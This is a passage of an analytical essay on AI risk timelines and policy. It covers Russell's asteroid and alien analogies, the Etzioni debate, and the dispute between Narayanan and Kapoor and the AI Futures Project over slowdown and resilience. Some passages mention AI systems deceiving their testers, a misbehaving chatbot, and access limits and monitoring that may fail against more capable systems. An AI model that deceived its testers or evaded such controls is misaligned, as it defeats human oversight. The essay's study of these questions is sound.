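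The push needed to deflect the asteroid grows slowly at first and then very quickly. It is about 0.4 cm per second in 2019, fifty years before impact, and about 0.5 in 2029, so the first ten years of waiting add only a quarter. Waiting from 2058 to 2068 multiplies it by eleven. On these figures, waiting until 2068 would be disastrous, but it would matter much less whether the push came in 2019 or 2029. The case for beginning immediately therefore has to rest on the time engineers need to design, build and test the equipment, which Russell said nobody can state in advance. His reason applies better to AI than to the asteroid, because nobody has a formula for how much harder ten years' delay would make AI safety, and so nobody can tell how much a delay now would matter.

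The two cases also differ in what people know about the threat. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well enough, they can calculate when it will arrive. Nobody can calculate AI's arrival date this way, and much of the dispute between Russell and the sceptics is about that date, which Russell's comparison takes as given. His asteroid is also certain to hit, whereas people disagree widely about the conditional risk from AI. If an asteroid had a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting, it might be sensible to keep watching before paying for a mission, as astronomers did with asteroid 2024 YR4, because more observations would usually settle the matter. Researchers have no comparably reliable way of narrowing down the risk from AI.

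Dangerous AI also differs from an asteroid in that it will arrive only if people build it. People can therefore postpone its arrival until they are ready, but some have a reason to hurry, because companies can make money by building more capable AI. This makes the arrival date in the subtraction partly a choice, although no single company or country makes it alone.

Finally, people would agree that the asteroid should be deflected, even if they argued about whether to ram it or tow it, and they could measure whether it was going to miss. AI researchers don't agree on a remedy. Russell wants to replace systems that pursue a fixed objective with systems that are uncertain about what people want, and therefore have a reason to ask and to accept being switched off. The Slate Star Codex review found this encouraging but noted that such a system has to begin with some set of possible human preferences,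 and can never learn the true ones if they are not in the set. Russell admitted that nobody had a working example that solved this.

Despite these differences, the asteroid is a counterexample to the general rule that distant problems aren't worth working on, because it is distant and requires early work. To show that AI does too, Russell still needs his separate arguments about how dangerous AI would be and how hard it would be to make it safe.

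### The message from the aliens

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses a different comparison, which TIME retold in a 2023 profile of him. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends back an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The alien case is closer to AI in some ways. The aliens are more capable than people, and nobody knows what they want, so there is no obvious equivalent of pushing an asteroid aside. The email also gives a range of arrival dates, which would be 2049 to 2069 if it came in 2019. With the same three preparation times as before, starting immediately would leave enough time in every case for an arrival in 2069, but not for an arrival in 2049 if the work took 50 years. People who read only the later date could have up to twenty fewer years than they thought.

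But the comparison assumes a reliable warning. The aliens who send the email presumably know when they will arrive, while AI researchers have only one another's forecasts, which disagree. A credible suspicion that aliens were coming would still justify some work, though not as much as a confirmed date, so it seems too strong to say, as a sceptic might, that people would be right to ignore an email from someone who only suspected it.

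The aliens in Russell's analogy also set out on their own, whereas researchers are building AI. TIME observed that Russell had spent the first half of his career hastening the aliens' arrival. By 2023 he was describing the problem as a race between general-purpose AI and the work of making it safe. Recent progress had made him think it much more likely that general-purpose AI would come first. He was still more hopeful on balance than a decade earlier, because governments had begun to listen after a March 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. He said "humanity returned to the office" when more than 30,000 people, including him, signed the letter.

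### The exchange with Etzioni in 2016

Three years before the asteroid article, Russell made much the same objection to Etzioni's survey. In that survey, 54 of the 80 fellows who replied (67.5%) put superintelligence more than 25 years away. The question, which AI Impacts reproduces, used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Russell had given that answer himself. He and Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about the danger of superintelligent AI from a question about when it would arrive. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that, since only 25% of the experts had answered "never", the headline could have been that 75% thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

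They also thought Etzioni had misread Bostrom. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a big breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict when it would come. He thought the experts in his surveys had put too little probability on late arrival dates, yet he was still one of the people most worried about the outcome. Unlike Etzioni, he had asked researchers about the outcome. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

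Russell's reply is a good answer to Etzioni's inference, but it doesn't show that the other fellows agreed with him. The survey answer "in more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500. If preparation takes 30 years, a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 should have wanted work to begin by 2015, while one who expected it in 2500 could have left it for centuries. Etzioni's survey therefore can't show how many of the 54 fellows who chose that answer thought there was time to wait.

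Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He agreed that people should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the rest, he wrote, "time will tell". He did not address the distinction between a late date and a low risk. If preparing for superintelligence takes decades, people who wait to see when it arrives will have too little time left to prepare.

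Dafoe and Russell also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom split others. Dafoe and Russell concluded that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it.

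The story shows how a limit can be real and still mislead people. Rutherford was right that splitting atoms by firing particles at them used far more energy than it released, but Szilard got round the problem with a different method. Someone who infers a distant arrival date from the limits of deep learning could be making the same mistake, if the missing idea is closer than it looks.

But Rutherford's dismissal is only one case, and Dafoe and Russell chose it because he turned out to be wrong so quickly. Writers could choose other cases where the doubters were right, or where the enthusiasts were wrong for decades, as with commercial fusion power. To learn how much weight an expert's dismissal deserves, someone would need to collect many such dismissals without knowing how they turned out, then count how often the technology arrived soon afterwards. The dangerous technology also arrived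 less abruptly than the example suggests. Szilard had his idea overnight, but physicists did not discover fission in uranium, which made it practical, until December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, about a decade after the idea. Whether a decade is enough warning depends on how long preparation takes.

### What Russell thinks now

In 2019 Russell asked for fairly little. He ended his chapter on the debate with a joke that the sceptics wanted a couple of bright people to start on preliminary aspects of the problem without panicking or banning AI research, and that the believers wanted exactly the same thing. By 2025 he was asking for much more. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised a statement, published on 22 October, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.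 The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says the ban should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support.

Russell signed the call for a prohibition. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This distinction is real, even if the word "prohibition" makes it sound like special pleading. A moratorium usually has an end date, whereas the signatories named conditions that developers would have to meet. They were no longer asking only for preparation to start earlier. They also wanted to hold back the arrival date until preparation was complete.

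When he signed, he doubted that the leading method would produce general AI. He told Handelsblatt in January 2026 that language models were running into limits. He thought reasoning models, which combine a language model with a search through many possible steps of thought, were closer to general AI but probably not enough either, and that the field needed new ideas. He gave about a 25% chance that these ideas would come before the investment bubble burst. He considered that a worse outcome than the bubble bursting first, because people would then have systems more powerful than themselves and no way to control them.

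Russell did not consider the other 75% safe. Whitworth's newspaper interview from December 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (reposted on a blog), reports that he expected general AI to arrive eventually even if the bubble burst. He hoped that a crash would give "a decade of respite" and that people would use it to redirect the technology towards safe systems. Anyone who accepts that preparation time matters as well as arrival date should see the limits of AI the same way. Those limits might provide extra years, but the extra years reduce the risk only if people use them to prepare.

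Russell restated his rule in a July 2026 podcast, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. Before people lose control of AI, Russell said, there is a transition that is much harder to notice, when the time left before loss of control becomes less than the time needed to solve the control problem. This is the same point as the latest safe start. He said that most of the people he talked to thought it had already passed. Their opinion is weak evidence, because nobody knows either length of time and the people Russell talks to are not a random sample. Gardels writes that AI has already entered the loss-of-control transition, but the quotations do not support this, since Russell was describing a point that comes before it.

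If the latest safe date to start preparing has passed, starting now is not enough. People would also have to shorten the preparation, perhaps by putting many more researchers on it, or delay the AI's arrival. Russell doesn't think delay alone is the right aim. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed pacing the development of the most advanced AI, Russell compared simply slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wanted a barrier that developers could cross only after demonstrating that a system was safe, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this too. The comparison is a little unfair to slowing down, which does give people more time to prepare, but that time helps only if they use it.

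Russell's doubts about language models have lasted through a year of rapid progress. In November 2026 he told an Estonian interviewer, in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, that they were still a craze, like the mid-1980s boom in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules). He saw arguments that older methods might turn out to be the right direction. He said that training a neural network amounts to training a circuit, even though people largely stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they could write programs. He granted that programs are hard to train, because a small change usually breaks them. He also warned that, within a year, models anyone can download might become so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people.

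That warning is about misuse and doesn't require general AI. Some of his other recent warnings depend more on short timelines than his 2019 argument did. He told NDTV in September that AI could definitely become an existential threat within years if people made mistakes in developing and governing it. In November, according to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. Someone who now expects general AI to arrive much later can reasonably discount these warnings, but would still need to answer his argument about preparation time.

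Other people who doubt that advanced AI will arrive soon, or don't know when it will, also want to start preparing now. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years" (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). She still wanted researchers to work on understanding and reducing the risks before it was too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are much more pessimistic than Russell about making superintelligence safe, but in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* they say they don't know whether smarter-than-human AI is close or a decade away. They don't predict a breakthrough tomorrow, but they see no barrier in principle to one, which is a reason to prepare.

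Some people accept that the risk must eventually be faced but still want to postpone most of the work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks from AI, because companies are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity. It also accepts that measures to protect people will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. This position is more careful than Ng's comparison with Mars, and it may be right about priorities, since time spent on one risk is time taken from another. But whether the work can wait also depends on how long safeguards would take to develop, and "not very close" describes only when the danger might arrive. If general AI is ten years away, the advice could be sound if safeguards would take five years, but it would already be too late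 to follow it if they would take twenty.

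## The case for adapting as AI develops, and its critics

Ng's comparison with Mars and the advice from Brookings both depend on dangerous AI being some way off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for leaving superintelligence until later, but their argument is meant to hold even if AI advances rapidly. They accept that AI will become far more capable and will probably keep improving indefinitely. But they expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, and they want governments to get better at coping with shocks in general instead of preparing for a distant superintelligence. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) treats this as a third view, separate from the belief that AI is hype and the belief that it is heading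 for superintelligence.

### Why better AI might change little for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps, each of which takes time: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and the technology diffuses as workplaces, habits and laws change around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices.

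Brittleness gives careful institutions a reason to adopt AI slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is close to shortcut learning, since the input predicted sepsis only because a doctor had already recognized it.

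But the argument doesn't require AI to stay brittle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so they don't think a breakthrough should count against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers who had warmed to their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

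Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, containing solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, with the columnist's bank, which still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

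The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mainly by Scott Alexander. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither is much evidence about catastrophic risk.

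The AI Futures Project's better point is that the important users are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists, without waiting for an outside organisation such as a hospital to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their analysis. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So slow diffusion is a good reason to expect jobs to change gradually, but it offers little protection against misuse, or against a dangerous system inside the company that built it. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, had accepted their view of the economy and rejected their view of safety. That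 is consistent, and they had said themselves that people could accept one without the other.

### Predicting electricity from the first Industrial Revolution

Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will happen after AI becomes far more advanced than it is now, and they don't claim that progress will stop there. They compare themselves to people at the start of the first Industrial Revolution. They write that those people could usefully have imagined an industrial society and planned for it, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They expect people who reach the next stage to be better able to prepare for the one after it.

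The comparison is right about detailed plans. Nobody in 1780 could have drafted sensible rules for computers, and general improvements such as better schools and courts would have helped no matter what came next. It is less convincing as a description of today. In 1780 no company was trying to build a computer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that they are trying to automate AI research. People can see the goal, even if they can't see what the resulting system would look like or whether the plan will work.

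The comparison also assumes a long gap between one stage and the next. The AI Futures Project put the gap between industrialisation and electrification at 50 to 100 years, and guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor had something similar in mind for AI, while admitting that the two had never said so. If safeguards take 30 years to develop, people can wait until they reach the next stage to start if they will then have 60 years, but not if they will have only five. Narayanan and Kapoor rule out a short gap because they reject "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's powers. The Industrial Revolution illustrates what would follow if they are right, but it isn't evidence against a fast takeoff.

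They have declined to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, on the grounds that such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. That is honest if they think nobody can know, but it makes it harder to work out when preparation should start.

### Speculative risk and asteroid 2024 YR4

Like Russell, who used an imaginary asteroid to argue for starting early, Narayanan and Kapoor use an asteroid to explain why they put catastrophic misalignment in a separate category. In early 2025, astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further observations resolved the uncertainty. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, however, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation probably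 won't settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people don't know whether the true risk is zero and research could help them find out. The risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was speculative in this sense, while the risk of nuclear war isn't. They think catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may be false. In the best-known version of that argument, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ran red lights or stole them, it would be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important.

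The AI Futures Project answered this with the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after its makers changed its instructions, apparently without testing the change properly. They briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. This is good evidence that companies don't always test systems carefully before release, but weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since Grok controlled nothing vital and its makers could still switch it off. A system that deceives its testers, the danger Russell described to the Senate forum, would be a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

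A speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment are true, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, the same as for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers kept observing.

The AI Futures Project took Narayanan and Kapoor to be suggesting that policymakers should neglect such risks, though it acknowledged that they did not explicitly recommend this. That reading is too harsh, because in their essay they ask governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy and to fund more research on AI risks. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats were among the valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. He and Kapoor oppose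 restricting people because of such a risk before research has shown that it is real.

### Probabilities with nothing behind them

Their second objection is to basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Policy analysts often multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, so that a 10% chance of a disaster counts a tenth as much as a certain one, and then choose the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor think a well-founded probability must come either from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, as when an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident, or from a precise model, as in poker. They say AI catastrophe has neither, so the published estimates are only personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can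 reject.

This objection is separate from the one about speculative risk, and their own examples show how the two come apart:

| Risk | Could the true risk be zero? | What the probability rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents | No | Many past accidents |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025 | Yes | A precise model of its orbit |
| Nuclear war | No | One past case and no precise model |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Yes, in their view | Neither, in their view |

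Nuclear war is the difficult case for them, and the AI Futures Project focused on it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project concluded that the probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than that of a nuclear war, but only by degree.

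A rough calculation gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. One nuclear conflict in about 80 years is a rate of 1 in 80 a year. Over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050, that gives

1 − (79/80)²⁵ ≈ 27%

which falls between the two Metaculus figures. So even a very poor reference class may be holding the forecasts together, and AI catastrophe doesn't have one. But the single case dates from 1945, when only one country had the bomb, and the AI Futures Project is right that no sensible forecaster would stop at that figure.

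The comparison does show that governments can act on a risk without agreeing on its probability. They have spent decades on arms control while experts disagreed about how likely nuclear war was. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still point out that nobody doubts nuclear weapons work, so arms control never depended on a contested theory. That is a fair reason to ask for more evidence before imposing costly restrictions on AI, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, which would also be a personal judgment.

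They also apply their standard unevenly. They want policymakers to worry about AI eroding social trust, but as the AI Futures Project pointed out, nobody has a precise model of that or even knows for certain that it will happen.

### COVID-19, antibiotics and the problem of hindsight

The AI Futures Project used a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, published on 3 March 2020, to show the harm that waiting for certainty can do. Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from how quickly it was spreading. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the frightening forecasts needed too many unproven assumptions. Cowen was unsure who was right, though he leaned towards the growthers.

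Delay was harmful because the virus spread exponentially. If cases double every three days (an illustrative figure), waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. But the example doesn't fit the AI dispute well, because the growthers had case counts, a simple model of contagion and a reference class of earlier pandemics, which is the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Alexander replies that many people at the time still insisted there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic. So the episode shows that people can demand too much evidence even when they have plenty, but not how they should act when they have very little.

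The AI Futures Project asked whether it was using hindsight unfairly by picking COVID-19 over scares that came to nothing, such as the 1910 fear of poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's Comet. It thought the choice was fair because it was asking people only to use the best tools they have and not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. This argument supports the principle, but the COVID-19 example has the same weakness as the Rutherford story, since one chosen case can't show how often such alarms are justified.

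How much false alarms matter depends on how much the proposed precaution costs. If it costs a thousandth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. If it costs a third as much, it is worth taking only if fewer than two alarms in three are false. Stocking up on masks in January 2020 was a precaution of the first kind. Research into AI safety probably is too, but a long halt to AI development may not be.

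The AI Futures Project listed antibiotic resistance, the $36 trillion US federal debt, climate change and unaffordable housing as slower crises, and said people now wish earlier generations had acted on each. It also asked ChatGPT for more examples without explaining why, and the fifth suggestion was "AI alignment". Because the list includes only problems that people regret not acting on sooner, acting sooner looks wise in every case.

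Antibiotics are the best of these examples. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, and careful prescribing would have been fairly cheap. But Fleming had already seen bacteria become resistant in the laboratory, and he knew what would slow it. Public debt is a weaker example, because borrowing also pays for things that later generations may be glad of, including wars and rescues. It shows that early action competes with other uses of the money, which is one reason people give for putting off work on superintelligence. Still, all four examples support the AI Futures Project's main claim, that a crisis 25 to 100 years away can merit some early steps. The project accepted that distant risks deserve some discount, because they are harder to foresee and prevent.

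Narayanan and Kapoor also choose historical cases knowing how they turned out. In their May 2026 essay, they recalled that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for its own use and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Officials and courts later undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case is still a good warning about early restrictions.

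### Resilience, and where the policies conflict

Their alternative to restriction is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their weak points against cyberattacks. It also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against engineered diseases. Such measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on anyone's forecast.

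Both sides support much of this. In 2025 the AI Futures Project counted Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", since both sides wanted transparency from AI companies, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor said the AI Futures Project's reply "mostly talks past us". But on 12 November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems must not have autonomous control of anything critical. They also agreed that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

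The joint essay also makes the disagreement more precise. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone builds and deploys this within ten years, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think such a system would need to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their three co-authors from the other side gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

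Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year, AI results in 2026 had contradicted that forecast, at least in mathematics. This supports the AI Futures Project's argument that AI will develop quickly. It also supports the case for policies that don't rely on forecasts, since this one failed even though both camps agreed on it.

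Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, such as licences for building powerful models or bans on models that anyone can download. They think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a model leaked. They would cautiously promote competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. It also doubts that resilience would be enough against misaligned AI, because defenders with powerful AI can hold off attackers with powerful AI only if the defenders' own systems aren't misaligned too.

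That last objection is the most serious, because resilience is a plan for harms that people survive. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment, by limiting what each system can reach and monitoring what it does. They wrote in September 2025 that this didn't "even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project accepts such controls as a way to gain time with systems at about human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable ones.

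By 2026 the argument had moved to whether governments should slow AI down. More than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists the AI Futures Project among those who have set out how the United States might do this. Narayanan and Kapoor object to "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who didn't cause them, or bypass normal lawmaking. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best ones.

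A slowdown may provide more time than the present gap between American and Chinese companies suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slow down or hold models back, Chinese companies have less to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor would still say that the time is wasted unless governments use it to build defences, and they complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

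Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes preparing for a slowdown without yet imposing one. Their recommendations, in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include transparency, resilience, and technology that would let rival countries check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Developing that technology restricts nobody, so most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation don't apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to be ready to change course. Because the technology would take years to develop, it is hard to put off until the need for it is certain.

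## When delay lowers the eventual risk and when it does not

A deliberate slowdown and a persistent technical limit both make dangerous AI arrive later. People who support pacing AI expect the extra years to make it safer, while many sceptics of the 2010s took comfort in a delay they expected without any deliberate slowdown. Russell replied that a later date doesn't by itself remove the danger. Whether he is right in a given case depends on both factors in eventual risk, the chance of arrival and the conditional risk.

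### A thirty-year delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI was certain to arrive in 2035 with a conditional risk of 10%, and that the limits of deep learning delay it to 2065. If nothing else changes, the eventual risk is still 10%. If safety work cuts the conditional risk by 2% of its value each year of the delay, that risk falls to 10% × 0.98³⁰, or about 5.5%. If the limits also imply a 20% chance that such AI never comes, the eventual risk is 0.8 × 5.5%, or about 4.4%.

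| What the delay changes | Risk if AI arrives in 2035 | Risk after the delay to 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date | 10% | 10% |
| Safety work also cuts conditional risk by 2% a year | 10% | 5.5% |
| There is also a 20% chance that it never arrives | 10% | 4.4% |
| Any of these, counting only catastrophes before 2050 | 10% | 0% |

The claim that limits affect dates and not eventual risk is exactly true only in the first row. It requires that the limits change neither the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives nor the risk if it does, unless the two changes cancel out. Whether brittleness makes a system more or less dangerous, whenever it arrives, is a separate question. Russell doesn't need the claim to be exact, because a 4.4% chance of existential catastrophe is still worth preparing for. But a sceptic could fairly object that limits that more than halve the risk do more than delay it.

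The last row is different because its zero comes entirely from when the counting stops. Dubhashi and Lappin's "foreseeable future" and Etzioni's 25 years set the same kind of cutoff.

### Arguments that it will never arrive

In the first paragraph of the *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) from the One Hundred Year Study (AI100), the Stanford panel doubted that superhuman robots were even possible. The rest of the overview is about how AI might change a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. Russell compared the panel's doubt to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, and thought "betting against human ingenuity" was no insurance against catastrophe.

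Human brains show that at least human-level intelligence is physically possible. But people may be unable to build everything that is physically possible, so a careful sceptic would argue that such AI is infeasible rather than physically impossible. The tone of AI100's reports has also changed. A new panel under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the project's third report on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists among the report's findings that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, and that few people had predicted where AI would be today. These findings are a reason to want an argument from anyone who says superintelligence is impossible, though they don't prove that it is possible.

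In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues said in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they had proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. Their proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. Given a supply of labelled examples, either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. They argued that an efficient method for learning human behaviour from examples could also solve this problem, and concluded that no such method exists.

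In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof. It works only if the learning method has to handle any examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including encrypted ones. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on ordinary photographs", the same proof would show that learning to classify photographs is intractable, yet a network learned to do this in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom. Guerzhoy added that nobody has proved that human-like AI is tractable, so it could still turn out to be intractable.

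Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible. Their argument depends on the idea of an ergodic process, in which averages over one long enough history match averages across all possible histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, yet a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so past data never properly represent the future. Machine learning comes with guarantees only when past data do represent the future. Their argument extends the old complaint about brittleness to every possible machine.

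The usual objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could obtain the equations for a brain or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but a machine might become intelligent in another way. Landgrebe and Smith say human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic surroundings without preparation. Evolution produced that ability without a mathematical model of the brain, so the lack of a model doesn't show that training could never produce something similar.

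Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. The hundreds of open mathematical questions that OpenAI's systems answered in 2026 count against this prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and ordinary life doesn't. They concede that flaws in AI tests can't prove their thesis, since particular failures don't show that no machine will ever succeed.

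Someone who gives these arguments a 20% chance of being right would multiply their estimate of the eventual risk by 0.8. Lowering the risk from 10% to 0.1% this way would require 99% confidence that dangerous AI will never arrive, and neither the proof nor the argument from ergodicity justifies nearly that much confidence.

### Whether later arrival is safer

People usually expect later AI to be safer because researchers will have had longer to work on safety. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. He expected more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as it became clearer which techniques the first superintelligence would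 use, though they would probably solve the easiest problems first. Delay might also give genetic engineering time to produce more intelligent people to manage AI's arrival, but this is more speculative.

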